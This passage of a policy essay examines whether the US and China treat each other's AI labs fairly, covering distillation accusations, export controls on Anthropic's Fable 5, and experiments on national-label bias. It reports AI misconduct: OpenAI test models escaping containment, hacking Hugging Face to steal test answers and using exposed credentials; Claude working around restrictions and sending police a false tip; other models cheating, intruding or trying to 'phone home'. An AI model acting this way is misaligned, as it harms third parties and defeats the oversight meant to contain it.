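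A spokesperson for China's Ministry of Commerce replied on 27 July that the American accusations had no evidence or legal basis and "effectively amount to a double standard" (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, 2026). The spokesperson also said that many American companies had distilled Chinese models, and that nearly 200 American start-ups had urged Washington not to cut off their access to Chinese models. The ministry promised to take all necessary measures if the United States substantially harmed China's interests.

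According to Asia Times, the Chinese news site Guancha complained that Americans who build on other companies' models are praised as engineers, while Chinese developers who do so are called thieves. Guancha's example was Inkling, the first model from the American company Thinking Machines Lab, which was built on DeepSeek's architecture and trained on data generated by Moonshot's Kimi K2.5.

The example shows that distillation happens in both directions, but Moonshot gives its models away for others to build on, while Anthropic's terms forbid customers to train competing models on Claude's output. Beijing is also poorly placed to argue for equal access. ChatGPT has never been officially available in mainland China, partly because OpenAI does not offer it there and partly because Chinese regulators do not want it.

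### What Washington did instead

*Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that by mid-October the United States had put no Chinese company on the Entity List over distillation. Z.ai was already on the list, but the Commerce Department had added it in January 2025, when it was called Zhipu, for allegedly helping China's military.

Trade may explain some of the restraint. In June a former Commerce Department official, Kevin Kurland, told Malay Mail (2026) that trade policy was "overshadowing" the list as a security tool. By then, Washington had not added anyone to the list since the previous October, the longest gap in more than ten years. The Pentagon was still expanding a separate list of companies it links to China's military, and announced that month that it would add Alibaba and Baidu, according to The Star's *US adds Alibaba, BYD and other Chinese tech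 champions* (2026).

Anthropic announced in October that it had cut the amount of reasoning others could extract from its models by 90 to 99% and had banned tens of thousands of accounts. Zhou writes that David Sacks suggested such defences made government action less urgent.

Two bills in Congress, neither of them law when Zhou wrote, would limit which AI models the government can buy or use. The China FIREWALL Act, introduced on 1 October, would stop federal agencies from using models developed by "foreign entities of concern", or software built on them. The Senate's draft defence bill for 2027 would bar the Department of Defense from buying or using models from ten named Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai and Alibaba. The ban would also cover models substantially derived from theirs, for example by distillation.

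As Zhou describes them, both bills would bar officials from using some models because of their origin, even if those models did well in tests. The defence bill might also cover Inkling, an American model, because Thinking Machines trained it on Kimi's output, though this is a guess about how officials would apply the text. Such a rule could exclude a model from San Francisco because it was trained on another model's output, while allowing Grok, whatever Grok's safety record.

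The strongest new measure is a Commerce Department rule on advanced American chips in overseas data centres, issued on 16 November, the day President Trump left for Asia, where he was to meet Xi Jinping. Chinese labs rent these chips because they cannot import the best ones. Reuters' *US to curb China's access to AI chips as Trump heads* (2026) lists Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil as countries where companies now need licences to obtain such chips. Data centres that serve customers in China must also identify their end users, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). The rule exempts systems used by online retailers and social media companies.

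Ten days later, The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reported that Moonshot expected the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or longer if it lost all its overseas computing. It also reported that Z.ai had planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, in November, but that defences against distillation had helped to delay it and the new rule could push it into 2027.

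The rule slows a careful Chinese lab as much as a careless one, so it gives neither a reason to test its models better, though safety researchers who fear powerful open-weight models might welcome the delay. The rule may also hinder work on safety. Analysts told CTV News in July that threats of sanctions could wreck attempts to start talks between the two governments on AI safety.

### Fable 5 and GPT-5.6

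Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department at 5:21 pm on 12 June 2026, within days of releasing Fable 5. The letter barred every foreign national from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5, including those living in the United States or working for Anthropic. The company could not check its users' nationality that quickly, so it switched both models off for everyone.

The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and also sells its own models. The researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify software flaws, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Officials feared that foreigners could use the method to access the model's full hacking ability.

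Anthropic thought this was a poor reason. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company wrote that the method amounted to asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. It said the flaws the model found were minor and already known, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them too. It also said that testers had spent thousands of hours on Fable's safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, and that applying the same standard to everyone would essentially stop all new releases.

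Anthropic was defending its own product, and the government did not publish its evidence, so outsiders could not judge who was right about the danger. But Anthropic's last argument is persuasive either way, because researchers have found jailbreaks for every major model and no other company had to withdraw a model for that reason.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the Commerce Department based the order on a 2018 export law and on a rule meant to keep technology from the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. The department had never before treated an AI model itself as a controlled technology, and it had advised companies three times between 2009 and 2014 that using software remotely was not an export. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

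Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls” Directive* called the order's breadth unprecedented and said it was unclear why the department had singled out Anthropic. Some people suspected a grudge, because the Department of War had declared Anthropic a supply chain risk in February after a dispute over military uses of its models.

On 26 June the department exempted certain trusted partners from the ban on Mythos 5, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) records that access returned the next day. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said his department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5".

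While Fable 5 was still offline, White House officials asked OpenAI to give its next model, GPT-5.6, only to partners the government had approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its launch. A source told Axios that officials made the request because the model had "Mythos-like" ability and they wanted to be sure the safeguards were adequate.

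OpenAI agreed, and on 26 June it opened GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies (Axios, *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions*, 2026). The company described the arrangement as voluntary (Fortune, 2026). Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that OpenAI did not want to release models this way in the long term.

After further tests by CAISI, OpenAI announced on 7 July that it would release the model to everyone two days later. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the administration had approved the release. A White House official denied this, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and pointing out that Trump's executive order of 2 June rules out compulsory licensing. A week earlier, however, Lutnick had spoken of approving Fable 5.

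US officials treated the two American companies differently. Anthropic received an order after it launched Fable, while OpenAI received a request before it launched GPT-5.6. OpenAI had been showing its model to officials for about a month, but Anthropic says it had also worked with the US government to test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before release. The treatment may have differed simply because OpenAI's model came second, when officials were already worried about models this capable.

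These cases also show that the US government can be harder on American models than on Chinese ones. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the day after Anthropic switched off Fable 5, and published its weights three days later. CAISI later found gaps in the model's safeguards against hacking, but American officials took no comparable action against it. GLM-5.2 was several months behind the best American models, which justifies some of the difference in treatment. The rest is probably because a letter from Lutnick can make a company in San Francisco withdraw a model overnight but can't force a company in Beijing to do so.

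The Fable order still restricted who could use the model. As written, it let American citizens keep using Fable 5 despite the jailbreak, and they lost access only because Anthropic could not distinguish them from foreigners.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack, including GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest version of GPT-5.6, and a more capable research prototype. It had turned off the filters that block dangerous requests in its public products. According to OpenAI (2026), the models were supposed to be confined to an isolated test environment, but they found a previously unknown flaw in software there and used it to reach the internet. They inferred that Hugging Face might have the answers to their test, then broke into Hugging Face's servers and took the answers.

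As far as the public record shows, Hugging Face was the first to detect the intrusion. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, the company said that it had detected an attack by an autonomous AI agent earlier that week. It did not know whose agent it was, and reported the break-in to law enforcement. OpenAI identified itself five days later, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

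OpenAI says its own security team had also noticed the unusual activity but does not say when, so it is unclear whether OpenAI knew before Hugging Face went public. Hugging Face had already begun containing the attack when the two companies made contact.

Other AI executives demanded more details. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, avoided questions about the attack at a press event on 23 July. OpenAI hired the security company CrowdStrike and asked the research groups METR and Redwood Research to assess what the models had done. On 28 July, OpenAI said the models had also used exposed passwords or similar credentials to get into four accounts on other services during the incident and a few more during other tests.

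Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he strongly believed OpenAI had meant no harm. TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI models escaped containment, hacked major AI application library* (2026) reports that Hugging Face ran the Chinese model it used for its investigation on its own servers. No data had to leave the company's computers, so the fears about data that led four governments to restrict DeepSeek's app did not arise.

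The official response was slow and came mainly from California, whose attorney general sued OpenAI in November. The Commerce Department had suspended Fable 5 in June over a suspected jailbreak, but it announced no suspension of GPT-5.6 Sol after that model took part in a real attack. One defence of this difference is that the public version of Sol had the filters that OpenAI had switched off for the test. The danger came from how OpenAI ran its laboratory, and withdrawing the model from customers would not have fixed that.

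### Anthropic's disclosure and the White House accord

On 9 October, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies, during tests and internal work. In most cases the model had worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. Anthropic called the impact minimal, but it cut off live internet access for all its internal tests.

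In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The site had marked the tip as spam, so it seems to have done little damage. Anthropic took about two months to detect and report the incident, a delay the police called "unacceptable". No penalty had been announced by early December.

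The federal government's broader response to such risks has been the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that President Trump signed with AI companies on 29 September. The name comes from an executive order of the same day that told federal agencies to call all AI "Super Intelligence", as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026).

Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that, under the accord, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have until 31 December to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

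Auditors could help with problems that arise during AI companies' internal work, which tests before release do not solve. During such work, OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face and Claude wrote to the Philadelphia police. An auditor who examined how a company isolates its tests might have spotted the weakness. But the accord is voluntary and the companies choose which auditors to hire, so much depends on how demanding the January standards are.

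None of the six companies is Chinese, so Chinese labs avoid the audits but also cannot earn the US government's trust by passing one.

### If a Chinese lab had attacked Hugging Face

Chatham House used the Hugging Face attack to criticise the measures that Washington and Beijing were arguing over. The models had run on American chips in an American data centre for an American company, so a ban on Chinese models would not have helped prevent the attack, nor would sanctions for copying. Government testing before release was voluntary, and the attack happened before the models reached that stage.

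Chatham House did not say how American officials would have responded to a Chinese lab, so what follows is inferred from how those officials behaved in other cases.

American officials would probably have reacted faster and more harshly if a Chinese lab had carried out the attack. Within a week of K3's announcement, they had accused Moonshot of theft and threatened it with sanctions, even though there had been no attack. A break-in at an American company would have given them a much stronger case. They also had a precedent, because in January 2025 the Treasury sanctioned two Chinese companies over hacking campaigns that it linked to the Chinese state. Those campaigns were deliberate, but officials might well have doubted a Chinese lab that called its attack an accident, whereas Delangue accepted OpenAI's explanation on the day it came forward. Supporters of a ban on Chinese models would surely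 have cited the attack, too.

Actual sanctions are less certain. Washington had not acted on its threat over distillation three months after making it. According to ABC News, Trump suggested in November that Lutnick might have delayed chip restrictions to avoid a "blow up" with China. A threat followed by months of bargaining seems more likely than an immediate ban, especially if the attack had come shortly before a summit with Xi.

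The closest real case is the escape of MiniMax's M4, but that model attacked only its own developer's systems, so it is weak evidence of how the US government would respond if the victim were American.

Governments would have a practical reason to treat Chinese labs somewhat more severely. California's investigators got OpenAI to tell them about incidents it had not made public. They could not have compelled a company in Beijing to do the same, and officials who cannot inspect a lab have few options besides restricting its products. That would justify restricting a Chinese lab more quickly if it refused to cooperate, but not if it came forward within five days and let outsiders examine what had happened, as OpenAI did.

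## Whether the differences in treatment are justified

Chinese officials and state media say that Western governments and newspapers condemn Chinese AI for faults they forgive in American AI. Some Western commentators instead suggest that safety critics hold American labs to every promise but expect nothing of Chinese ones. Both could be right, because the first complaint is mostly about officials and national security reporters, while the second is about researchers and watchdogs who read system cards.

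### The Chinese charge

In *Dividing AI into 'virtuous' West, 'sinister' others risky algorithm* (2026), a column in the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, Li Yang argues that a safety problem is no less serious when a Western model causes it. Li accepts that worries about AI safety are legitimate but says they should rest on technical evidence, then lists American failures. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, Claude sent the Philadelphia police a false tip, and Google's Gemini got into the systems of three real companies during security tests. Meta disclosed that its Muse Spark model had exploited a flaw in another company's service, and Microsoft's Copilot reportedly had a flaw that could leak data.

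The listed incidents show that American models are not inherently safe. They don't show that American models are less safe than Chinese ones, partly because the public learned of some of these incidents from the companies themselves. Anthropic reported the false tip, and Meta reported what Muse Spark had done. MiniMax's account of its M4 model breaking out of a test is one of the few comparable Chinese disclosures, so a short list of Chinese incidents could mean either that few occurred or that few were disclosed.

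Li was answering a Guardian article by Phillip Inman, which Li took to suggest that American technology came with safeguards and good intentions that Chinese technology lacked. A summary by the Indian news agency IANS, *Why nations need to be wary of China's cheap AI* (2026), gives a different impression. Inman worried that DeepSeek stores its chatbot users' data in China and may disclose it to the authorities, and that cheap Chinese technology would hollow out British industry. He also wanted Britain to "better tame US AI", which hardly implies that American AI is benign. But he recommended rejecting Chinese AI and only taming American AI, so Li could fairly ask why the remedies should differ.

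Chinese officials have made the complaint in broader terms. Opening the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July, Xi Jinping called on all countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept in the field of AI" (*Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping*, 2026). The day before, a Chinese state television reporter told Lin Jian, a Foreign Ministry spokesman, that The Economist had called China's open-source AI a trap. Lin replied that China opposed "drawing lines along ideological difference" (Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian's Regular Press Conference on July 16, 2026*, 2026). Later that month, the Chinese Ministry of Commerce used the words "double standard" to object to American threats over distillation, not to criticism of Chinese labs' safety.

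Beijing's own plans weaken Xi's complaint. Nine days before his speech, Fortune (2026) reported that Chinese officials had met Alibaba, ByteDance and other companies to discuss limiting foreign access to China's most advanced models, including open ones. Leaking or stealing the technology might become a national security offence. If adopted, the proposal would stretch the concept of national security much as the US Commerce Department did when it barred foreigners from Fable 5.

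Some independent Western writers accept part of the charge. Chatham House argued in July that governments learn little about how to govern a model from knowing where it comes from. It cited UK AISI research in which every model tested sometimes cheated to reach its objective. An essay in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) criticised the assumption that more American AI is good for American security and more Chinese AI is bad for it. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* (2025) asked policymakers to start from a detailed understanding of how people use Chinese models. These claims are narrower than Li's, because a government could judge every model by its behaviour and still find that many Chinese ones do worse.

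Li left out some of the best evidence for the charge that Chinese labs are held to a stricter standard. CAISI compared DeepSeek's models with those of OpenAI and Anthropic but not with Grok, and during the scandal over Grok's sexual images, the Pentagon announced that Grok would join its network. But the Commerce Department forced Anthropic's Fable 5 offline over a suspected jailbreak and took no comparable action against the Chinese model GLM-5.2.

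### The opposite charge

Critics imply the second complaint more often than they argue it. Dean Ball came close to arguing it when he asked whether California or the EU would try to make Moonshot follow their rules. Critics could make a stronger argument from specific cases. Sixty British lawmakers wrote to Google about a model card that came 22 days late, while Z.ai missed a deadline it had accepted in Seoul and received no such letter. Researchers called xAI reckless in the same month that reviewers praised Kimi K2 without asking how Moonshot had tested it. Nine Chinese companies published safety results for fewer than 4% of their releases, and nobody abroad complained about most of the omissions.

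If critics press only the labs that listen, careful labs spend time and money on testing while careless ones can win customers by releasing sooner. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that one company can freely publish the weights of a model that another would consider too dangerous to release openly. Something close to this happened in July 2025, when Moonshot released K2 on the same day that OpenAI delayed its open-weight model to run more safety tests.

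Özcan and her co-authors work at the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, and their report is slight evidence for the complaint. They fault Meta for releasing its latest open models without a public assessment against its own safety framework, and Mistral for having a framework that covered only the filtering of users' requests. They name no Chinese developer in that passage, although elsewhere they discuss DeepSeek's R1 as an open model close to the frontier.

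The Future of Life Institute has given several Chinese labs failing grades and told them to publish safety frameworks, and SaferAI and FAR.AI have published harsh test results. The complaint that critics expect nothing of Chinese labs is therefore exaggerated, though it is much more accurate for newsletters and open letters than for scorecards and laboratory tests.

### Western labs made promises

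If critics were enforcing promises, they would be hardest on companies that had signed commitments, wherever those companies were based. This explains much of the anger at Google, and why the statement against Anthropic focused on pledges the company had weakened.

Critics and lawmakers were silent about Z.ai, although its lapse was clearer than Google's. Mistral, a French lab, missed the same deadline, and no lawmakers campaigned over that either, although Özcan and her co-authors criticised its framework. Nationality may therefore have had little to do with the silence. Critics may simply watch the labs whose models they use and seldom check which labs signed which commitments.

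Boaz Barak and Samuel Marks criticized xAI mainly by comparing it with what other labs publish, rather than with the promises it had signed in Seoul. One can make the same comparison for Moonshot, which had signed nothing.

### Western labs are closer to the frontier

If critics care mainly about the frontier, more capable models should draw more criticism, and broadly they have. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 drew less criticism than Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and officials published an assessment of Kimi K3 within a week, whereas they had held back their R1 results for months. GLM-5.2 is an exception, since Zvi Mowshowitz thought it was about as close to the frontier as K3 but discussed missing safeguards only for K3.

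A model's lag behind the leaders is a weak reason to ask less of its developer, because the leaders keep improving. Critics wanted a model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 because a model that capable might help someone build a weapon. A Chinese model six months behind the leaders in July 2026 would have had roughly the abilities of the best models of January 2026, ten months after Gemini 2.5 Pro came out. If Gemini's abilities justified asking for a card, the Chinese model's abilities would justify it more.

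A trailing Chinese model would add little danger if the stronger models already on the market helped with the same requests. But OpenAI and Anthropic put filters around theirs, and K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks. For someone whose requests the American products refuse, the weaker model may be the most useful one available.

### Critics can influence Western labs

It is sensible for campaigners with limited time to focus on labs that might respond. The British lawmakers soon got some answers from Google DeepMind in London, and a letter to Beijing would probably have achieved less. Governments face the same difference in how likely labs are to respond, as the cases of Fable 5 and GLM-5.2 showed.

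But Chinese labs do sometimes respond to foreign critics. Z.ai answered the Future of Life Institute's survey, while xAI and Mistral did not. DeepSeek published a policy on severe risks some months after the Institute recommended a framework, though the recommendation may not have been the reason. DeepSeek also revised its privacy policy before its app returned to South Korean stores.

These companies want foreign users and have many. Hall cites a Mozilla report that seven of the ten most-used models on the marketplace OpenRouter in August 2026 were Chinese and open-weight. Chatham House quotes an estimate from the venture capital firm a16z that about 80% of start-ups using open models depend on Chinese ones.

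Critics can also press American companies that distribute Chinese models. Microsoft offered R1 on its cloud service within days of the model's release, and a journalist or senator could have asked what tests for dangerous capabilities the company had run first. An answer from Microsoft would have been nearly as useful to the public as one from DeepSeek.

It is therefore fair for critics to send more letters to London than to Beijing, because they have more influence in London. But a reviewer should still mention that a Chinese model came with no dangerous-capability tests, since this takes only a sentence and the review's readers are deciding whether to install the model.

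### Nobody can recall open weights

Nobody can undo the release of a model's weights, so critics who worry about irreversible releases should be hardest on open-weight models and should speak up before the weights come out. In July 2025 the opposite happened. K2 drew praise even though Moonshot could not recall it, while the condemnation went to Grok 4, which xAI could still repair. Reactions came closer to the expected pattern in 2026, when British and American officials assessed K3 four days before its weights came out and Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for more tests.

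Özcan and colleagues give two more reasons to take extra care with such releases. Even well-meaning users sometimes weaken a model's safeguards without noticing when they fine-tune it (train it further on new data). Licences also do little to prevent misuse. Meta's terms forbade military use, but Chinese researchers allegedly used its models for military purposes.

These points apply as much to Meta's and Mistral's open models as to DeepSeek's. A rule against releasing untested weights would fall mainly on Chinese labs, because most of the best open-weight models are now Chinese, but it would not be a double standard if officials applied it fairly. A ban on Chinese open models alone would be harder to defend on these grounds, since it would leave similar American and French weights online and do nothing about copies that criminals already had.

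Li treats openness as a safety advantage because organisations can inspect an open model and keep their data on their own machines. This answers worries about data well but doesn't answer worries about misuse, since a criminal has the same control over an open model as a hospital does.

Open models help some safety researchers. Hanna Foerster, a doctoral student at Cambridge, told Hall that it is much harder for academics who study attacks on computer systems to get special access to closed models than for those who study defence. Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face added that safety increasingly depends on the system around a model, including what an agent has permission to do. The company that installs an open model controls that system, so it should share the blame when the model does damage.

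### Chinese firms answer to a state that can demand data

The restrictions on DeepSeek's app in early 2025 fit this reason well. A German data-protection authority also found that the app was unlawfully transferring users' data to China and asked Apple and Google to remove it, according to the Atlantic Council. Michael Wooldridge, an Oxford AI professor quoted by Inman, thought it reasonable to assume that the Chinese state could see what people typed into the chatbot.

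Samm Sacks's argument about servers, reported by Semafor, implies that downloaded weights are a different case. The Atlantic Council writes that open models run on a user's own hardware "do not send anything anywhere". War on the Rocks notes that most users of Chinese open weights run them locally but many others do not, so the distinction matters in practice.

This reason therefore can't justify rules that exclude model weights because of their origin. The China FIREWALL Act would bar federal agencies from using Chinese models, even on the government's own machines. According to Lawfare, an annual defence bill had already ordered the Pentagon to remove DeepSeek's models from its systems within 30 days. The Lawfare contributor argues for examining such models component by component.

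To justify these rules, supporters need to point to a different danger, such as a model that secretly acts against its user. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) makes this argument in a joint report published in November, warning that Chinese models may behave differently "in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect".

Cohere, a Canadian AI company, may have found an example. Franzen (2026), in *Cohere's test caught an open source Qwen3.8 model trying to 'phone home'*, reports that during a cybersecurity test in an isolated environment, one of Alibaba's open models tried to send a test file to an Alibaba cloud server in Beijing. The environment blocked the connection. Cohere saw this less than once in every 100,000 calls to the model, and when its researchers repeated the prompt, the model did the task as asked.

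At that rate, a million similar calls would produce fewer than ten attempts. Ordinary testing could easily miss them, but they could still matter to a bank. The Atlantic Council's remark is therefore true of weights stored on a disk, but not necessarily of an agent with internet access.

The test doesn't show that anyone at Alibaba intended this. The model may have picked an address that was common in its training data. Developers on X called the experiment limited and flawed, and pointed out that Cohere sells competing models. American models have also made connections they should not have, most seriously when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. A company can guard against this with both Chinese and American models by blocking outgoing connections it has not approved.

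Evidence of a deliberate backdoor in a Chinese model would justify much stricter treatment of its developer. But a suspicion that no test could disprove would count against every Chinese model, no matter how well it behaved.

### Chinese law and language

Another defence of Chinese labs is that they report to regulators rather than to the public. Critics who accept this should be more lenient only about the risks that Chinese law requires someone to check. Özcan and colleagues write that China's 2023 rules concentrate on content, intellectual property and users' rights, and put less weight on testing advanced models for unexpected behaviour. Passing a check under these rules is therefore some evidence of whether a chatbot will produce banned content, but little evidence of whether it can help someone make a virus.

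The Future of Life Institute's reviewers seem to have made roughly this distinction when they graded Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud. The defence can't explain K2's reception, because the newsletters that praised the model did not discuss Moonshot's testing.

Anyone who accepts this defence must also accept it for Western labs. If a private filing in Beijing is enough for Moonshot, a private filing with the EU's AI Office should be enough for Google. Most critics of missing cards would reject both, since they can't use a filing they can't read to judge how dangerous a model is.

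The known cases suggest that the language barrier hides few safety disclosures from Western critics. Moonshot's technical report on K2 and DeepSeek's paper in Nature were both in English, and early reviewers missed them because they were published after the models were released. Translating CAICT's reports would help little, because they usually omit the models' names.

Foreign readers could still miss smaller notices on Chinese websites. Settling the question would require a count by people who search in both languages. Until someone does that count, language looks like a minor cause of the gap.

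### Dependence on a rival

The concern that Chinese AI will be hard to remove once it is widely used fits Washington's behaviour better than most of these reasons, and it has little to do with safety lapses. The House Homeland Security Committee compares Chinese AI to Huawei and ZTE telecoms equipment. Another House committee called that equipment a threat in 2012, but small rural carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked. Removing it took years and a great deal of public money. Lawfare reports that seven senators made the same comparison when they asked the Commerce Department to scrutinise Chinese models.

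A government that feared dependence on Chinese models would act against all of them, with little regard for test results, and would act more forcefully as they became better and cheaper. The two bills in Congress fit this pattern, as do the threats of sanctions against Moonshot that followed K3's success. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, rejects both banning Chinese models and ignoring their risks, but it recommends that the United States "go on offense against China's AI developers" and take direct action to weaken them.

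Governments may reasonably prefer not to depend on a rival for important technology. China does too, and its regulators do not want ChatGPT in the mainland. But a Chinese lab can do nothing to remove this concern, because relying on even a careful one means depending on China. When officials call restrictions based on this concern safety measures, Li's accusation becomes hard to answer. The misleading label also hides the real trade-off from the public, because a ban on cheap models costs start-ups money whether or not it makes anyone safer.

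### Experiments with national labels

No two releases differ only in their country of origin, so comparing cases can't fully isolate the effect of nationality. Researchers can isolate it with an experiment in which they show people the same thing, tell half of them that it is American and half that it is Chinese, and compare the reactions.

*The persuasive power of large language models* (Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst, 2026) reports an experiment with 403 American adults. Participants read about a new chatbot, either the American "DiscoveryAI" or the Chinese "ZhengheAI". They rated their trust in it, then debated with it for three rounds about government surveillance or whether social media makes people stupid. Both chatbots were in fact OpenAI's GPT-4o, instructed to argue against the participant's opinion. The researchers excluded anyone who could not afterwards recall the chatbot's name and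 country.

Before speaking to the chatbot, participants thought it less honest and well-meaning if it was labelled Chinese rather than American, but the label made no difference to how competent they thought it was. The gap in this kind of trust was small, at 0.26 standard deviations. A randomly chosen person with the American chatbot would show more of this trust than a randomly chosen person with the Chinese one about 57% of the time, compared with 50% if the label had no effect.

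The label did not noticeably change how far people's opinions moved. On average, they shifted about ten points towards the chatbot's side on a 100-point scale, and Liu and colleagues could rule out all but a small difference between the two labels. Participants were also no more likely to argue with the Chinese chatbot.

None of them judged a safety lapse, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about critics and governments. Lower trust in a Chinese developer's motives might lead people to treat a missing system card as a sign of bad intentions, which would support the Chinese charge. But it might also lead them to expect no card and say nothing, which would support the opposite charge.

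Germani and Spitale (2025) tested AI judges for the same kind of bias in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*. They asked four models (OpenAI's o3-mini, xAI's Grok 2, a Mistral model and a DeepSeek reasoning model) to rate their agreement with 4,800 short statements on subjects such as healthcare and Taiwan. Each model rated every statement ten times, each time with a different claim about the author or none.

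All four models agreed less with the same statements when told that "a person from China" had written them. The effect was largest for DeepSeek's model, whose agreement fell by 6% overall. On international politics, agreement fell by 24% for DeepSeek's model, 14% for Grok 2 and 3% for o3-mini.

This was not always simple hostility. DeepSeek's model gave a statement in favour of Taiwanese independence an agreement score of 85% when it was attributed to "a person", and 0% when it was attributed to a Chinese person. Its explanation was that a Chinese person should follow Beijing's One-China principle. On the war in Gaza, the model gave slightly higher agreement scores to statements attributed to a Chinese person.

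Grok 2 also gave statements on international politics lower scores when they were attributed to DeepSeek's model. Of these results, this comes closest to testing the effect of a national label on an AI system, though the lower scores could reflect DeepSeek's own reputation rather than its country. These models are old, and newer ones may behave differently. But laboratories often use AI models to grade other models' answers, and those that compare Chinese and American models could avoid this problem by hiding the models' names from the grader.

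*Institutional Trust and the Domestic AI Advantage* (2026) compares the attitudes of DeepSeek and ChatGPT users in China. The comparison can't isolate the effect of the country label, because the two chatbots also differ in quality, price and availability.

None of these experiments showed people the same safety lapse attributed to a Western company in one version and a Chinese company in another, so the effect of nationality alone on how harshly critics judge a lapse is untested. Researchers could easily test it by giving journalists or legislative staff a short report about an AI company that released a powerful model without a system card, changing only whether the company was in Boston or Hangzhou, and asking what should happen next.

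### What unequal treatment does to a shared rule

Writers disagree about which side is treated unfairly, but they mostly agree that unfair treatment makes a common safety rule harder to reach. In the speech where Xi complained that the concept of national security was being stretched, he also asked for AI to always remain under human control and for a global framework based on consensus. The Chinese Ministry of Commerce likewise complained about double standards while asking for more dialogue on AI. The Chinese government is in effect telling the US government that cooperation on safety depends on better treatment of Chinese companies.

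That may partly be a bargaining position. Xi used the same speech to promote China's new World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which Chatham House describes as a counterweight to American influence.

Holding American labs to a stricter standard than Chinese ones would weaken American support for a shared rule. Many American legislators could share Ion Stoica's doubt about restricting American developers while capable Chinese models are free to download. If a law binds only the labs within its reach, those labs can point to Chinese releases whenever someone proposes to strengthen it. David Sacks had already used K3 in this way.

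Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) suggests that Britain use its G20 presidency to seek global guardrails against losing control of powerful AI, and says this would require both the United States and China. Earlier attempts have failed for reasons other than double standards. The declaration from the February 2025 Paris summit had 64 signatories, but the United States and Britain did not sign, and Özcan and colleagues note that the declaration did not address the particular problems of advanced AI.

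One proposal would let a developer release a model more openly only as far as it has shown the model to be safe. This rule would treat Meta, Mistral and Moonshot alike, regardless of country. But its proponents also warn that outsiders currently can't check whether a company follows its own safety framework, or whether the framework works. Governments that distrust each other's labs would need such a check before relying on a common rule, and CAISI and CAICT now publish too little about the labs in their own countries to provide it.
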